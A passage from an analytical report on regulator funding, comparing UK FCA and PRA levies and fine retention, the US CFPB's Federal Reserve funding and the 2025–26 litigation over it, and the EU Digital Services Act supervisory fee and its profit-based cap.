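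The industry may still have had some influence. Some members of the FSA's board, which approved its budget, also held jobs in finance. Banks could also complain to ministers about the cost of supervision, and ministers could repeat the complaint as a concern about competitiveness. The records aren't enough to distinguish fully between pressure from politicians and pressure from the firms that lobbied them.

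More supervisors would not have solved everything, because the international capital rules of the time let RBS operate with very little capital to absorb losses. The FSA estimated that RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 was only about 2% of its risk-weighted assets under the stricter definition adopted after the crisis. A bank like RBS would now need at least 9.5%.

### How the two regulators raise their money

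In 2013 two regulators replaced the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how those firms treat their customers and behave in markets, so a bank pays fees to both regulators. The FCA also supervises many thousands of smaller firms, such as financial advisers and consumer lenders.

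The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets each regulator make its own fee rules. Under *Schedule 1ZA The Financial Conduct Authority* (2023), part of that Act, the FCA can charge what it considers necessary to meet its expenses, repay certain borrowing and maintain adequate reserves. It can recover unpaid fees as a debt.

Each regulator works out its annual funding requirement, the sum it needs to recover from firms. It divides this among "fee-blocks", groups of firms that do similar business, broadly according to the work each group creates for the regulator. Within most blocks, it charges each firm by a measure of size, such as a bank's deposits, an insurer's premiums or an adviser's income. It consults on the rates in spring and makes the final rules in summer.

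For 2026/27 the FCA (2026) set its annual funding requirement at £788.9 million. It used £72.4 million from fines to reduce bills, which left £716.5 million for firms to pay, 0.7% more than the year before. The PRA's total was £345.3 million, 1.4% less than the year before, according to the Bank of England's *2026/27* statement on fees and levies. That total includes £16.2 million in narrower charges, such as a fee for firms that use their own approved models to calculate risk.

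The largest fee-blocks are very different in size:

| Fee-block | Firms | Costs to recover | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA: advisers and brokers | 9,260 | £107.2 million | £11,600 |
| FCA: deposit takers | 653 | £102.7 million | £157,000 |
| FCA: firms trading on their own account | 558 | £70.5 million | £126,000 |
| FCA: portfolio managers | 2,542 | £61.5 million | £24,000 |
| FCA: consumer credit firms with full permission | 10,208 | £60.2 million | £5,900 |
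| PRA: deposit takers | 655 | £206.4 million | £315,000 |
| PRA: life insurers | 124 | £57.3 million | £462,000 |

The averages leave out minimum fees and rebates. Most firms pay much less than the average because a few large firms pay much more.

Most of the FCA's budget, £754.8 million, covers its ordinary work. The rest pays for what it calls exceptional projects, which often involve putting new laws into effect, such as the regulation of cryptoassets. The FCA charges these projects to the fee-blocks they concern. In 2025/26, for example, it charged a special block of 44 lenders £6.9 million for its investigation of car loan commissions. It is not recovering the cost of that work in 2026/27 and will consult in 2027 on who should pay, according to its consultation paper, FCA (2026).

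### One firm's bill

Suppose a firm of financial advisers has an income of £5 million, does no other regulated business and is not supervised by the PRA. Its bill from the FCA for 2026/27 is:

| Part of the bill | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fee | Flat rate | £2,200 |
| Fee on income above £100,000 | 4,900 × £2.697 | £13,215 |
| Contribution to the FCA's supervision of financial soundness | £13,215 × 0.10094 | £1,334 |
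| Rebate from fines | 6% of £13,215 | −£793 |
| Total | | £15,956 |

The firm pays about 0.3% of its income in fees. This is about one part in 45,000 of the money the FCA collects, so the firm's closure would barely reduce the total.

Unlike the OCC, the FCA charges higher rates as a bank grows. Its fee is about £16 for each £1 million of deposits in the lowest band, £20 in the middle band and £27 above £13.4 billion. The PRA also weights its charges towards the largest banks, and explained in its consultation *Regulated fees and levies* (2026) that the firms that could do most harm to financial stability should be the main contributors.

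That policy increases payer concentration. At these rates, a bank with a tenth of the deposits that count towards the charge, about £420 billion, would owe the FCA about £11 million before any rebate, or 1.4% of the FCA's annual funding requirement. It would owe the PRA at least £20.6 million, or 6% of the PRA's total. Both shares are well below Washington Mutual's share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's assessments.

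### What happens to the fines

British law removes most of the PRA's and FCA's financial incentive to impose more fines, although it does not send every fine to the Treasury. American law does that with the OCC's fines.

The FCA can deduct its enforcement costs for the year from the fines it receives and must pay the rest to the Treasury. The Treasury decides which costs count. HM Treasury's 2013 *Directions to the Financial Conduct Authority (“FCA”) by the Treasury* allowed the direct costs of the enforcement division but excluded general overheads, several teams and a quarter of the cost of the division's lawyers.

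The FCA must use the money it retains from fines for the benefit of firms, and can't spend it on extra staff. It gives firms the money as a rebate on the following year's fees. Under the FCA's *Financial Penalty Scheme*, a firm that it has fined gets no rebate that year. The law also forbids the FCA to consider its own expenses when it sets its policy on the size of fines.

Suppose the allowable enforcement costs are £70 million. If the FCA collects £50 million in fines, it keeps all of it and firms' bills fall by £50 million the next year. If it collects £300 million, it keeps £70 million and the Treasury gets £230 million. The FCA's budget is the same in both cases.

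This rule dates from the *Financial Services Act 2012*. Before then, all fines went to benefit firms. In 2012/13, the first year under the new rule, the FSA received £381.8 million in fines and kept only £40.6 million, according to COVER's *Financial penalties retained by FCA used to cut fees*. The PRA runs a similar scheme on a much smaller scale. In 2025/26 it collected £1.9 million and kept £1.5 million.

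The FCA still has a weak incentive to fine firms, because the fines it retains reduce the industry's fees. Without retained fines, firms' FCA bills for 2026/27 would have been about 10% higher, and the FCA would probably have faced more complaints. In 2025/26, it planned to cut firms' fees for the first time in more than a decade, even though its annual funding requirement was rising by 3.8%. It could do this because it had doubled the amount it retained from fines, according to Credit Strategy's *FCA plans fee structure changes while overall costs set to fall*.

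The scheme may also make firms more willing to accept spending on enforcement. Once fines exceed the allowable costs, an extra £1 million of allowable enforcement spending reduces the Treasury's share by £1 million and costs law-abiding firms nothing. The Treasury's definition of allowable costs limits how much enforcement spending the FCA can recover from fines.

### Who restrains the totals

Anyone can comment on the proposed fees, but in 2026 the comments affected how the FCA divided its costs among firms more than how much it spent. In March the FCA proposed to recover £788.9 million, and in July it confirmed the same figure after receiving nine responses. After one trade body objected, the FCA stopped charging general insurance brokers for a project on financial advice that did not concern them. It also found that it had charged the wrong projects to firms that take responsibility for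 other firms' agents, and reduced the increase in their fee block from 4.4% to 0.6%.

The PRA consulted on its proposed budget from 17 April to 15 May and received no responses. Its fee year had begun on 1 March, so it was already spending that budget when the consultation opened. It then reduced the proposed total by £1.3 million because it needed less for what it called "workforce adjustment".

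The silence is hard to interpret. Firms may have seen no reason to object to falling fees. Banks also have much more at stake in the PRA's decisions on capital requirements, so they may prefer to focus their lobbying there.

Firms can also make their views known through advisory panels. By law, both regulators must maintain panels of people from the industry and consider their advice, and the FCA must also have a panel that represents consumers. These panels can criticise a budget but can't block it, so the industry doesn't have the veto that Masciandaro and colleagues worried about. A panel of large fee-payers might still persuade a regulator in private.

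The Bank of England's board of directors, the Court, sets the firmest limit on the PRA's funding. It does not allow the Bank's core levies as a whole to rise by more than consumer price inflation. In 2026/27 these levies pay for the PRA, the Bank's work on monetary policy and financial stability, and its supervision of payment and clearing systems. Their total rises by 3%, to £715 million.

The limit applies to the total, not to each levy, so the PRA shares a capped budget with other parts of the Bank. It could find it harder to expand in a year when they also needed more money. The policy levy's operating costs rise by 8% and the PRA's levy falls by 1%, but the Bank attributes both changes to its mix of investment projects, so they don't show that its other work took money from supervision. Still, a supervisor can lose control of its budget to its parent organisation even if neither politicians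 nor banks control that budget.

The FCA's fee powers contain no equivalent cap. Its board approves the fee rules, and Parliament doesn't vote on its budget. The FCA also collects levies for other purposes, such as action against illegal moneylenders, and needs ministers' consent for some of these levies. The 2026 fee rules record no such consent for the FCA's own fees.

The FCA has to account for its spending afterwards, in a report to the Treasury that goes to Parliament. The House of Commons Treasury Committee can call the FCA's leaders to give evidence and can criticise them publicly. The Treasury also appoints the FCA's chair and chief executive, which gives ministers influence over its priorities but no control over its fees.

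### What the payers complain about

The complaints the FCA received in 2026 were mostly about fairness and transparency. One trade body thought information about the FCA's spending was fragmented and asked whether some fee-blocks were subsidising others. The FCA replied that its work programme sets out its costs and that it allocates them according to what firms have permission to do.

A trade body asked why the costs charged to mortgage advisers and brokers had risen by 1.3% when the budget for the FCA's ordinary work had risen by only 1%. The FCA answered that these firms were helping to pay for exceptional projects with larger budgets, which covered cryptoassets, the rewriting of financial rules and a campaign called InvestSmart.

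The disputed 0.3 percentage points come to about £70,000, or £15 for each of the block's 4,789 firms. The rate that mortgage advisers pay on each £1,000 of income fell by 11.7%, because the block's total income had grown. The complaint makes more sense as an objection in principle to paying for projects that seem to have little to do with mortgages.

The increase in minimum fees is more serious for small firms. The FCA has raised these fees in stages since 2022 to reflect the basic cost of regulating a firm. In 2026, the minimum fee for a consumer credit firm with full permission and an income of up to £50,000 rose from £1,500 to £2,200. The new fee is at least 4.4% of such a firm's income, compared with about 0.3% for the advisers with £5 million. A trade body asked the FCA to delay the increases and use its reserves to cover the shortfall. The FCA refused, but said this would be the last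 of the staged increases.

One complaint concerned an FCA office that oversees the anti-money-laundering work of professional bodies, such as those for lawyers and accountants. Only 22 bodies pay for the office, and one of them objected that a disproportionate share of the cost fell on the few largest. The FCA did not defend the arrangement in its reply. It plans to take over the bodies' anti-money-laundering work itself. When it does, the office will close, and the FCA said it would consult on a new fee model.

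Firms also pay for services the FCA has little control over. In 2026/27 it is collecting £117 million for debt advice in England, 13.5% more than the year before. It is also collecting £86 million for the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, up from £70 million. A firm's total bill may therefore have risen sharply even though the FCA's own costs have barely changed.

### London Capital & Finance

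The FCA can set its own levy, but that has not always given it the capacity to supervise well. London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold "mini-bonds", a risky way for the public to lend money to a company. When LCF went into administration in January 2019, more than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million, according to the government's announcement *Independent investigation into the FCA’s regulation and supervision*.

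The FCA had authorised London Capital & Finance (LCF) to do certain kinds of business, but mini-bonds were not regulated. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, investigated the FCA's role, and the Treasury published her report in December 2020. She concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF effectively and had paid too little attention to its unregulated business, which let LCF use its authorised status to promote risky and possibly fraudulent investments. She held the FCA's executive committee and its former chief executive, Andrew Bailey, responsible for that approach (City A.M., *FCA failed to properly regulate London Capital & Finance, inquiry finds*).

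Her recommendations show where she thought the FCA lacked capacity. Its staff needed better training to spot fraud, and supervisors needed to look at a firm's business as a whole. Staff answering public calls needed clear instructions to pass fraud allegations to supervisors, according to Financial Planning Today's *Gloster*. In its response, *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, the FCA apologised for its errors and accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it.

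The FCA could have raised its levy to pay for training. The other two changes depended mainly on what managers told their staff to do. As with Northern Rock, the regulator had information that it did not use well. A larger budget alone would not have fixed this, although staff with fewer firms to watch might have had more time to look into warnings.

LCF paid so little that fear of losing its fees is unlikely to explain the FCA's leniency, but the way the FCA charges fees might have mattered. Most fee-blocks charge firms for their regulated business, so LCF's mini-bonds probably added little or nothing to its bill. The FCA could have spread the cost of watching such business across other firms, but those firms might reasonably have objected.

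### Pressure from ministers

When Parliament replaced the FSA, it dropped the regulator's duty to consider the UK's competitive position. In 2023 it brought back a stronger version, giving the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective to support the UK's international competitiveness and its growth in the medium to long term. This objective ranks below their main ones, which for the PRA include the safety and soundness of firms.

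Ministers have pressed the regulators to do more for growth. In July 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced changes to financial regulation known as the Leeds Reforms, and called for more growth-friendly regulation in her annual Mansion House speech to the financial industry. The next day the founder of the Transparency Task Force, which campaigns for users of financial services, wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee about what the announcements meant for consumer protection (*Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP*, 2025).

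The growth objective now affects even how fees are set. In its 2026 consultation, the PRA argued that proportionate fees support the UK's competitiveness. It also cited the Treasury's November 2024 letter of recommendations, which set out the government's economic policy. The PRA abolished its £1,500 application fee for new credit unions and friendly societies to make it easier for them to start up. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has said he wants it to be a regulator "that supports growth, helps consumers and fights crime".

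A regulator can support growth without becoming lenient, for instance by processing applications faster or no longer collecting data that nobody uses. The budgets for 2026/27 are also ambiguous. The FCA's core budget rose by less than inflation and the PRA's fell, but the PRA attributed most of its reduction to lower costs, and neither regulator said that ministers had asked for a cut.

Ministers nevertheless seem to influence these regulators more than the fees do. If the bank with a tenth of the deposits left the UK, the FCA could recover the lost fee by raising other firms' bills by about 1.4%. The Treasury would lose far more, in taxes and jobs. A large bank that wants lighter supervision therefore has a better chance of persuading ministers, who can propose changes to the law and choose the regulators' leaders.

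Evidence from before the 2008 crisis also suggests that supervisors felt more pressure from politicians than from their dependence on fees. McCarthy felt he had to reassure the prime minister about how few people supervised HSBC, and no similar evidence has emerged of concern about a bank's fees. The comparison is limited because officials are more likely to write down an answer to the prime minister than a private worry about income. It is also too early to tell whether the pressure of 2025 and 2026 has made supervision milder.

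In 2009, the House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the Financial Services Authority's new willingness to challenge banks, but noted that toughness was fashionable at the time. It warned that when the next boom came, the regulator would need the confidence to take unpopular decisions "in the face of both industry and the political class".

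## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes consumer finance rules and examines how large banks and many other lenders treat customers. Unlike the British regulators, it charges no levy to the firms it supervises. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without a yearly vote in Congress. Even so, it has lost more than a third of its staff since January 2025, under leaders who wanted to close it.

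### A claim on the central bank's income

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the collapse of subprime mortgage lending. Each year or quarter, the director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that sum from its "combined earnings". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025) that the appropriations committees may not review the transfers and that the director does not need the White House budget office's consent to the bureau's financial plans.

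The Act caps the transfers at a percentage of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted for inflation. The cap was 12% until July 2025. For fiscal 2026 the adjusted expenses come to about $7.2 billion, so the old cap would have allowed about $862 million. A director who needs more can ask Congress for an appropriation.

Congress chose this arrangement partly because of OFHEO, whose levy had needed congressional approval every year. In its report on the 2010 bill, the Senate Banking Committee said that funding outside the appropriations process was essential to a financial regulator's independence, and cited the pressure legislators had put on OFHEO.

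A levy would also have avoided appropriations, but with Federal Reserve money a lender cannot reduce the bureau's income by switching charters, merging or failing. The transfers eventually leave less for the Treasury, so Judge Amy Berman Jackson was right only in a narrow sense when she wrote in the district court's opinion that none of the money came from taxpayers.

### What counts as an appropriation

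Lenders could not lobby for a smaller fee, but they could challenge the bureau's funding in court. A payday lenders' trade group, the Community Financial Services Association of America, sued over a 2017 rule that limited lenders' repeated attempts to withdraw money from borrowers' accounts. The group argued that the bureau's funding violated the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law".

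A federal appeals court agreed in 2022 and struck down the rule. It objected that the bureau drew its money from an agency that did not depend on Congress for funding either, which put the bureau two steps away from legislators' control. This reasoning also threatened everything else the bureau had done, because the same money had paid for it.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). It had to decide whether a standing law that lets an agency choose its own budget, up to a cap, counts as an appropriation. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and authorise spending it for designated purposes, and that the Dodd-Frank Act does both. He relied on the practice of early Congresses, which often set only a maximum and let officials decide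 how much to spend, and which let the customs service and the Post Office pay expenses out of the money they collected.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought this test too weak to protect Congress's control of public money. He objected that the test would allow Congress to let the executive take as much money as it wanted from a named source forever. He also found no precedent for the bureau's combination of permanent funding, a budget it set itself and money from another self-funded agency.

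Alito's worry has some practical force. Congress can repeal a standing appropriation, but the President can veto the repeal, so an agency may keep money that majorities in both houses want to take away. A yearly appropriation ends unless Congress renews it, so the agency's supporters have to win a vote each year.

The majority's test should also protect levy-funded supervisors. The laws that fund the OCC and the Federal Housing Finance Agency each specify a source of money (charges on firms) and a purpose (the agency's expenses). Neither law sets a dollar cap, but the test does not require one. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices in the majority, added that Congress had continued to use flexible funding arrangements up to the present.

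Because levies are compulsory, they raise a separate constitutional question about whether Congress can let an agency decide how much to charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which the Federal Communications Commission sets telephone companies' contributions to a fund that subsidises phone and internet access. The majority held that Congress did not have to set a figure or a rate, because the law gave the Commission enough guidance about how much to raise and what to spend it on. Congress could therefore probably let a new supervisor set its own levy, if the law described the supervisor's duties clearly.

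### A director who would not ask for money

The 2024 ruling settled that the bureau could lawfully receive the money, but its director still had to request it. Under a 2020 Supreme Court decision, the President can dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 President Trump, who wanted the bureau "totally eliminated", made Russell Vought its acting director. Vought also ran the White House budget office, from which the Dodd-Frank Act had freed the bureau.

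Vought immediately told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would skip its next transfer, calling the bureau's balance of $711.6 million excessive. He also ordered staff to stop work. A staff union and several consumer groups sued. In March 2025 Judge Jackson found that the bureau's leaders were trying to shut it down, and she banned mass layoffs while the case continued. When an appeals court loosened the ban in April, the bureau tried to dismiss nearly 90% of its employees, and the court restored the ban. The government denies that it ever planned to close the bureau, but Vought said in an October interview that he wanted to close it and would probably succeed within two or three months.

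Congress weakened the bureau by more ordinary means in July 2025, when it lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%. This reduced the most the bureau could receive in fiscal 2026 to $466.8 million. The bureau had avoided annual budget fights because its funding came from outside the appropriations process, but Congress still nearly halved its maximum income in a single vote, with the President's support.

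### The dispute over "combined earnings"

That November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argued in an opinion requested by Vought that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation, and since 2022 it had paid out more in interest than it earned. On this reading, the Federal Reserve had no earnings to transfer, so Vought had no duty to request any. He asked Congress for money instead, with no assurance of getting it, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026). The bureau expected to run out of money early in 2026.

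Fortune (2025) reported that the theory had circulated among conservative lawyers since the Federal Reserve's losses began, but that no court had tested it.

Jackson rejected the theory on 30 December. Some dictionaries define earnings as what remains after costs, but the Office of Legal Counsel subtracted only the Federal Reserve's interest payments and ignored its other expenses, an approach that matched no definition anyone had produced. In the law on what the Federal Reserve pays the Treasury, Congress wrote "net earnings" when it meant profits. The theory would also have forced the central bank to weigh the bureau's budget whenever it considered raising interest rates, and Jackson saw no sign that Congress had wanted that. The Federal Reserve thought it had a legal duty to pay, and had never refused a request.

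The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor argued in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) that Judge Jackson's reading created a serious constitutional problem because it let the bureau draw money while the Federal Reserve was losing it. The objection has some basis in the 2024 ruling. Thomas treated the Federal Reserve's surplus as public money because it would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, and there is no surplus to send in a year when the Federal Reserve loses money. But the Federal Reserve was already losing money when the Court upheld the arrangement, and the losses only postpone its payments to the Treasury.

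Two other federal courts have since agreed with Jackson. In March 2026 a judge in California ordered the bureau to keep requesting money. The order has no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). In September a judge in Oregon, ruling for a coalition of states, held that the director has a duty to request funds and that refusing violated the separation of powers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought* shows that the Oregon case was still open in November.

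Vought requested money in January and March 2026, under Jackson's order. However, the law lets the director decide how much is "reasonably necessary", and the California order repeats that wording. A court can order a hostile director to request money, but it would find it harder to decide how much.

### Staff and budget in 2026

In March 2026 the bureau proposed a new round of layoffs, which it said would leave enough staff to meet its legal duties. A memo attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal, for a Limited Remand* (2026) sets out the plan. These are its five largest divisions:

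| Division | Posts authorised, fiscal 2025 | Staff in 2026 | Staff to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Operations | 341 | 255 | 133 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Research, monitoring and rules | 228 | 142 | 125 |
| Consumer complaints and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
| Whole bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

The bureau would lose 53% of its remaining staff but 78% of its remaining supervisors. Research and rule-writing would lose only 12%.

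The memo claimed it would be "mathematically impossible" to obey the new cap without cutting staff. The claim had some basis, because pay alone exceeded the new cap, at $526.4 million of the $806.4 million budget for fiscal 2025. The Justice Department said the bureau needed $677.5 million a year to comply with Jackson's injunction and that its reserves would run short by the end of 2026.

In June, the appeals court refused to let the layoffs begin and sent the plan back to Judge Jackson (*National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Three weeks later, the bureau's chief financial officer told her that the bureau could now afford its existing staff indefinitely, as long as spending rose no faster than an index of employment costs. According to Banking Dive, the officer credited cost savings and attrition.

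A rough calculation suggests that the bureau could have kept its remaining staff under the lower cap. Pay and benefits came to about $306,000 per authorised post in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the roughly 1,100 people left in July would cost about $336 million, leaving about $131 million under the cap for everything else. The fiscal 2025 budget had allowed more than twice as much for those other costs. The lower cap therefore rules out a return to the bureau of 2024, but it did not require the leadership to halve the remaining staff.

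The bureau can also afford its staff because it is doing much less. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent director* (Sweet, 2026) describes the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return, and says much of its recent activity has been undoing earlier work.

Staff may still leave without layoffs. In May the bureau announced that it would end most remote work and move employees to a new headquarters in Washington with space for about 550 people, almost the same as the number in the layoff plan. Employees in the former regional offices had until mid-July to agree to move or lose their jobs.

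Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced Vought as acting director in August (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director, on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). The court has paused its decision on the layoffs until 60 days after Johnson's confirmation or 3 January 2027, whichever comes first (Orrick, 2026, *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation*).

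Congress remains divided over the bureau's funding. In June, all 11 Democrats on the committee backed a bill to restore and secure it (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). A month later, Vought urged a House panel to restrict the funding further, as Law360 reported in *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

### Two market regulators that depend on Congress

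The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects fees from the industry, but they do not make it independent of Congress, which sets its budget each year. Stock exchanges pay the SEC a small charge on share sales, which brokers usually pass on to investors, and the SEC adjusts the rate so that the fees offset its appropriation. In 2025 heavy trading brought in the full amount early, so the SEC cut the rate to zero in May, and its budget did not increase.

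The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, has no such fee to offset its costs. It received $365 million from taxpayers in fiscal 2024, about a sixth of the SEC's budget. Presidents of both parties have proposed charging the industry, but Congress has not agreed.

Control by Congress did not prevent the SEC from losing staff either. By May 2025 the SEC had lost roughly 15% of its employees, mostly through voluntary departures, although Congress had kept its budget flat. The OCC, which is funded by levies, was also shrinking and later cut its levy rates.

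### What limited the damage

A levy would not have protected the CFPB from Vought. He could have set the levy at or near zero, and the firms paying it would have had little reason to object. A yearly appropriation would have let Congress specify what the CFPB must spend, but a Congress willing to lower the cap was unlikely to use that power to protect the bureau.

Specific legal duties gave the bureau more protection than its source of money did. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve "shall" transfer the money, and the bureau must run a complaints hotline and appoint an ombudsman for student loans. Jackson could write those duties into her injunction, and people who relied on the services could sue when the bureau stopped providing them. The protection was slow and incomplete, since many employees spent months on forced leave while the case continued.

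Detailed duties also protect a service better than they protect strict supervision. It is easy to tell whether a hotline exists, but much harder to prove that a supervisor is examining too few banks or asking too few questions. The March plan would have kept 81 of the 116 people who handle complaints, and the bureau maintained that 77 supervisors were enough to meet its legal duty to examine firms.

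## The European Union's supervisory fee on very large online platforms

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal content and other online risks. Like OFHEO, it charges the cost of this supervision to a small number of very large companies. But the DSA limits each company's fee to a share of its profit, so some of the biggest platforms have reportedly paid nothing.

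The Commission can designate any service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A designated service must assess and reduce the risks it creates, and the Commission can fine its owner up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The number of designated services reached 28 in August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

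### What the fee covers

The fee pays for designating and supervising these services, including the cost of staff, outside experts and computer systems. The EU budget, not the fee, covers general policy work and enforcement against smaller services.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the detailed rules. Each June the European Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year. It sends each company a provisional bill by the end of September, allows two weeks for comments, and makes a final decision by the end of November. Companies pay by the end of December, so the money arrives just before the year it funds.

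A new supervisor funded this way needs other money to start. The Commission spent €26.9 million enforcing the DSA between November 2022 and the end of 2023, all of it from the EU budget. The figures below come from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* and from its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026).

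| Fees charged in | To pay for | Total fees | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2 million | €45.8 million |
| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million | €42.6 million |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million | Not yet reported |
| 2026 | 2027 | €42.9 million (estimate) | |

The total for 2026 is lower because the Commission must deduct the €15.7 million it didn't spend in 2025 from the €58.5 million it expects to spend in 2027, not because it is cutting supervision. If it overspends, it adds the difference to a later bill. These adjustments keep fees close to costs but leave little room to build up reserves like the OCC's.

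### How the Commission divides the bill

The Commission divides the total among services based on their monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a weight of 1, and the weight rises by 0.2 for each further 10 million. Google Search has 364 million users, according to the Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, so its fee before any cap is about seven times that of a service just over the threshold. A company with several designated services pays for each of them.

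British regulators group firms into fee-blocks by type of business, but the DSA applies one measure to shops, social networks and search engines. It also has no equivalent of the OCC's surcharge for troubled banks. A platform under several investigations pays the same as one with the same number of users and no investigations, provided neither reaches the cap.

### A cap based on profit

Under the DSA, a company's fee can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. The Commission counts the profit of the whole corporate group, because the group's money is available to pay the fee. A group that made a profit of €1 billion can owe at most €500,000, and one that made a loss owes nothing.

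The Commission still has to recover its full costs, so it divides the shortfall from the capped companies among the others, again according to their number of users. If that pushes another company over its cap, the Commission repeats the calculation.

Suppose supervision costs €50 million and four invented companies share the bill:

| Company | Users | Profit | Share by users | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
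| A | 200 million | €80 billion | €20 million | €40 million | €38 million |
| B | 150 million | None (a loss) | €15 million | €0 | €0 |
| C | 100 million | €8 billion | €10 million | €4 million | €4 million |
| D | 50 million | €16 billion | €5 million | €8 million | €8 million |

B's loss and C's cap leave €21 million to collect from A and D. D can pay only another €3 million before it reaches its cap, so A pays the remaining €18 million. A has 40% of the users but pays 76% of the costs.

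The method also fails to raise the full amount if profits fall far enough. If A's profit halved to €40 billion, its cap would drop to €20 million. The four companies could then pay no more than €32 million between them, and the Commission could not charge anyone for the remaining €18 million. The regulation has no provision for such a shortfall. The risk is remote under the DSA, since raising €50 million requires combined profits of only €100 billion, but it would be serious in an industry where most companies lose money.

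A cap like this is defensible because it stops the fee from pushing a struggling company further into loss. But profit is a poor guide to how much supervision a company needs. A company with hundreds of millions of users and high revenue can still make a loss in a given year, perhaps because it is investing heavily.

### Who has paid

Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported, from preliminary figures supplied by unnamed sources, that neither Amazon, which had revenue of $514 billion in 2022, nor X (formerly Twitter) would pay a fee in the first year. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing either.

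Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta were to pay about €31 million between them, or 69% of the total. Google's part was €22 million, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. That is nearly half of the Commission's fee income, a far larger share than Washington Mutual provided at the Office of Thrift Supervision.

I think this concentration is less dangerous than it looks. Google can't change supervisors without giving up its European users, and if its fee fell, the Commission could collect the difference from other companies that were below their caps. The fee is also tiny for Google, since under the cap a company that owes €22 million must have made a profit of at least €44 billion the year before.

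It is hard to tell how the shares have changed since. The 2023 regulation requires the Commission to report the fees charged to each company, but its annual reports give only the total and omit the number of companies that paid. There are fewer payers than designated services, because Google alone has five services and some companies may owe nothing. Amazon has probably become a payer, since it has gone to court over its 2025 fee.

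### The challenge by Meta and TikTok

Meta and TikTok sued the Commission over their 2023 fees. TikTok objected to the use of "flawed third-party estimates" of its user numbers, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Meta complained that companies recording a loss paid nothing, even if they created more work for the regulator, so other companies paid too much.

The Commission estimated each service's users with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers platforms report, as it does when designating services. The Commission answered that companies counted users in different ways and that some kept their figures confidential, so it couldn't compare them reliably.

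In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), however, the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data to count users. The fee depends on how many users a service has relative to the others, so it made sense to count users the same way for every service.

The Commission wrongly put the method in an annex to each company's bill. The judges considered the method an essential part of setting the fee, so the DSA required the Commission to put it in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can block before it takes effect. The court rejected the Commission's objection that it would have to keep updating such a regulation.

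TikTok also challenged the Commission's rules on the profit cap, charging the shortfall to other companies, and estimating staff costs. The court annulled the decision on another ground, so it didn't rule on these points. Meta's complaint about loss-making companies is therefore unresolved. The Commission could change how it redistributes the shortfall, but only legislators can remove the cap, because it is in the DSA itself.

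### What happened to the money

Neither company got an immediate refund. The court had found no error in the obligation to pay, and it worried that refunds could leave the Commission without the money to supervise. It kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission replaced them, but for no more than 12 months after the judgments became final.

The Commission appealed against both judgments, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). The appeals were still pending at the end of March 2026, so the judgments were not final and the 12 months had not begun. In June 2026 the Commission was still using the 2023 regulation to estimate the next year's fees. Parliament and the Council will be able to object if the Commission writes the method into a new delegated act.

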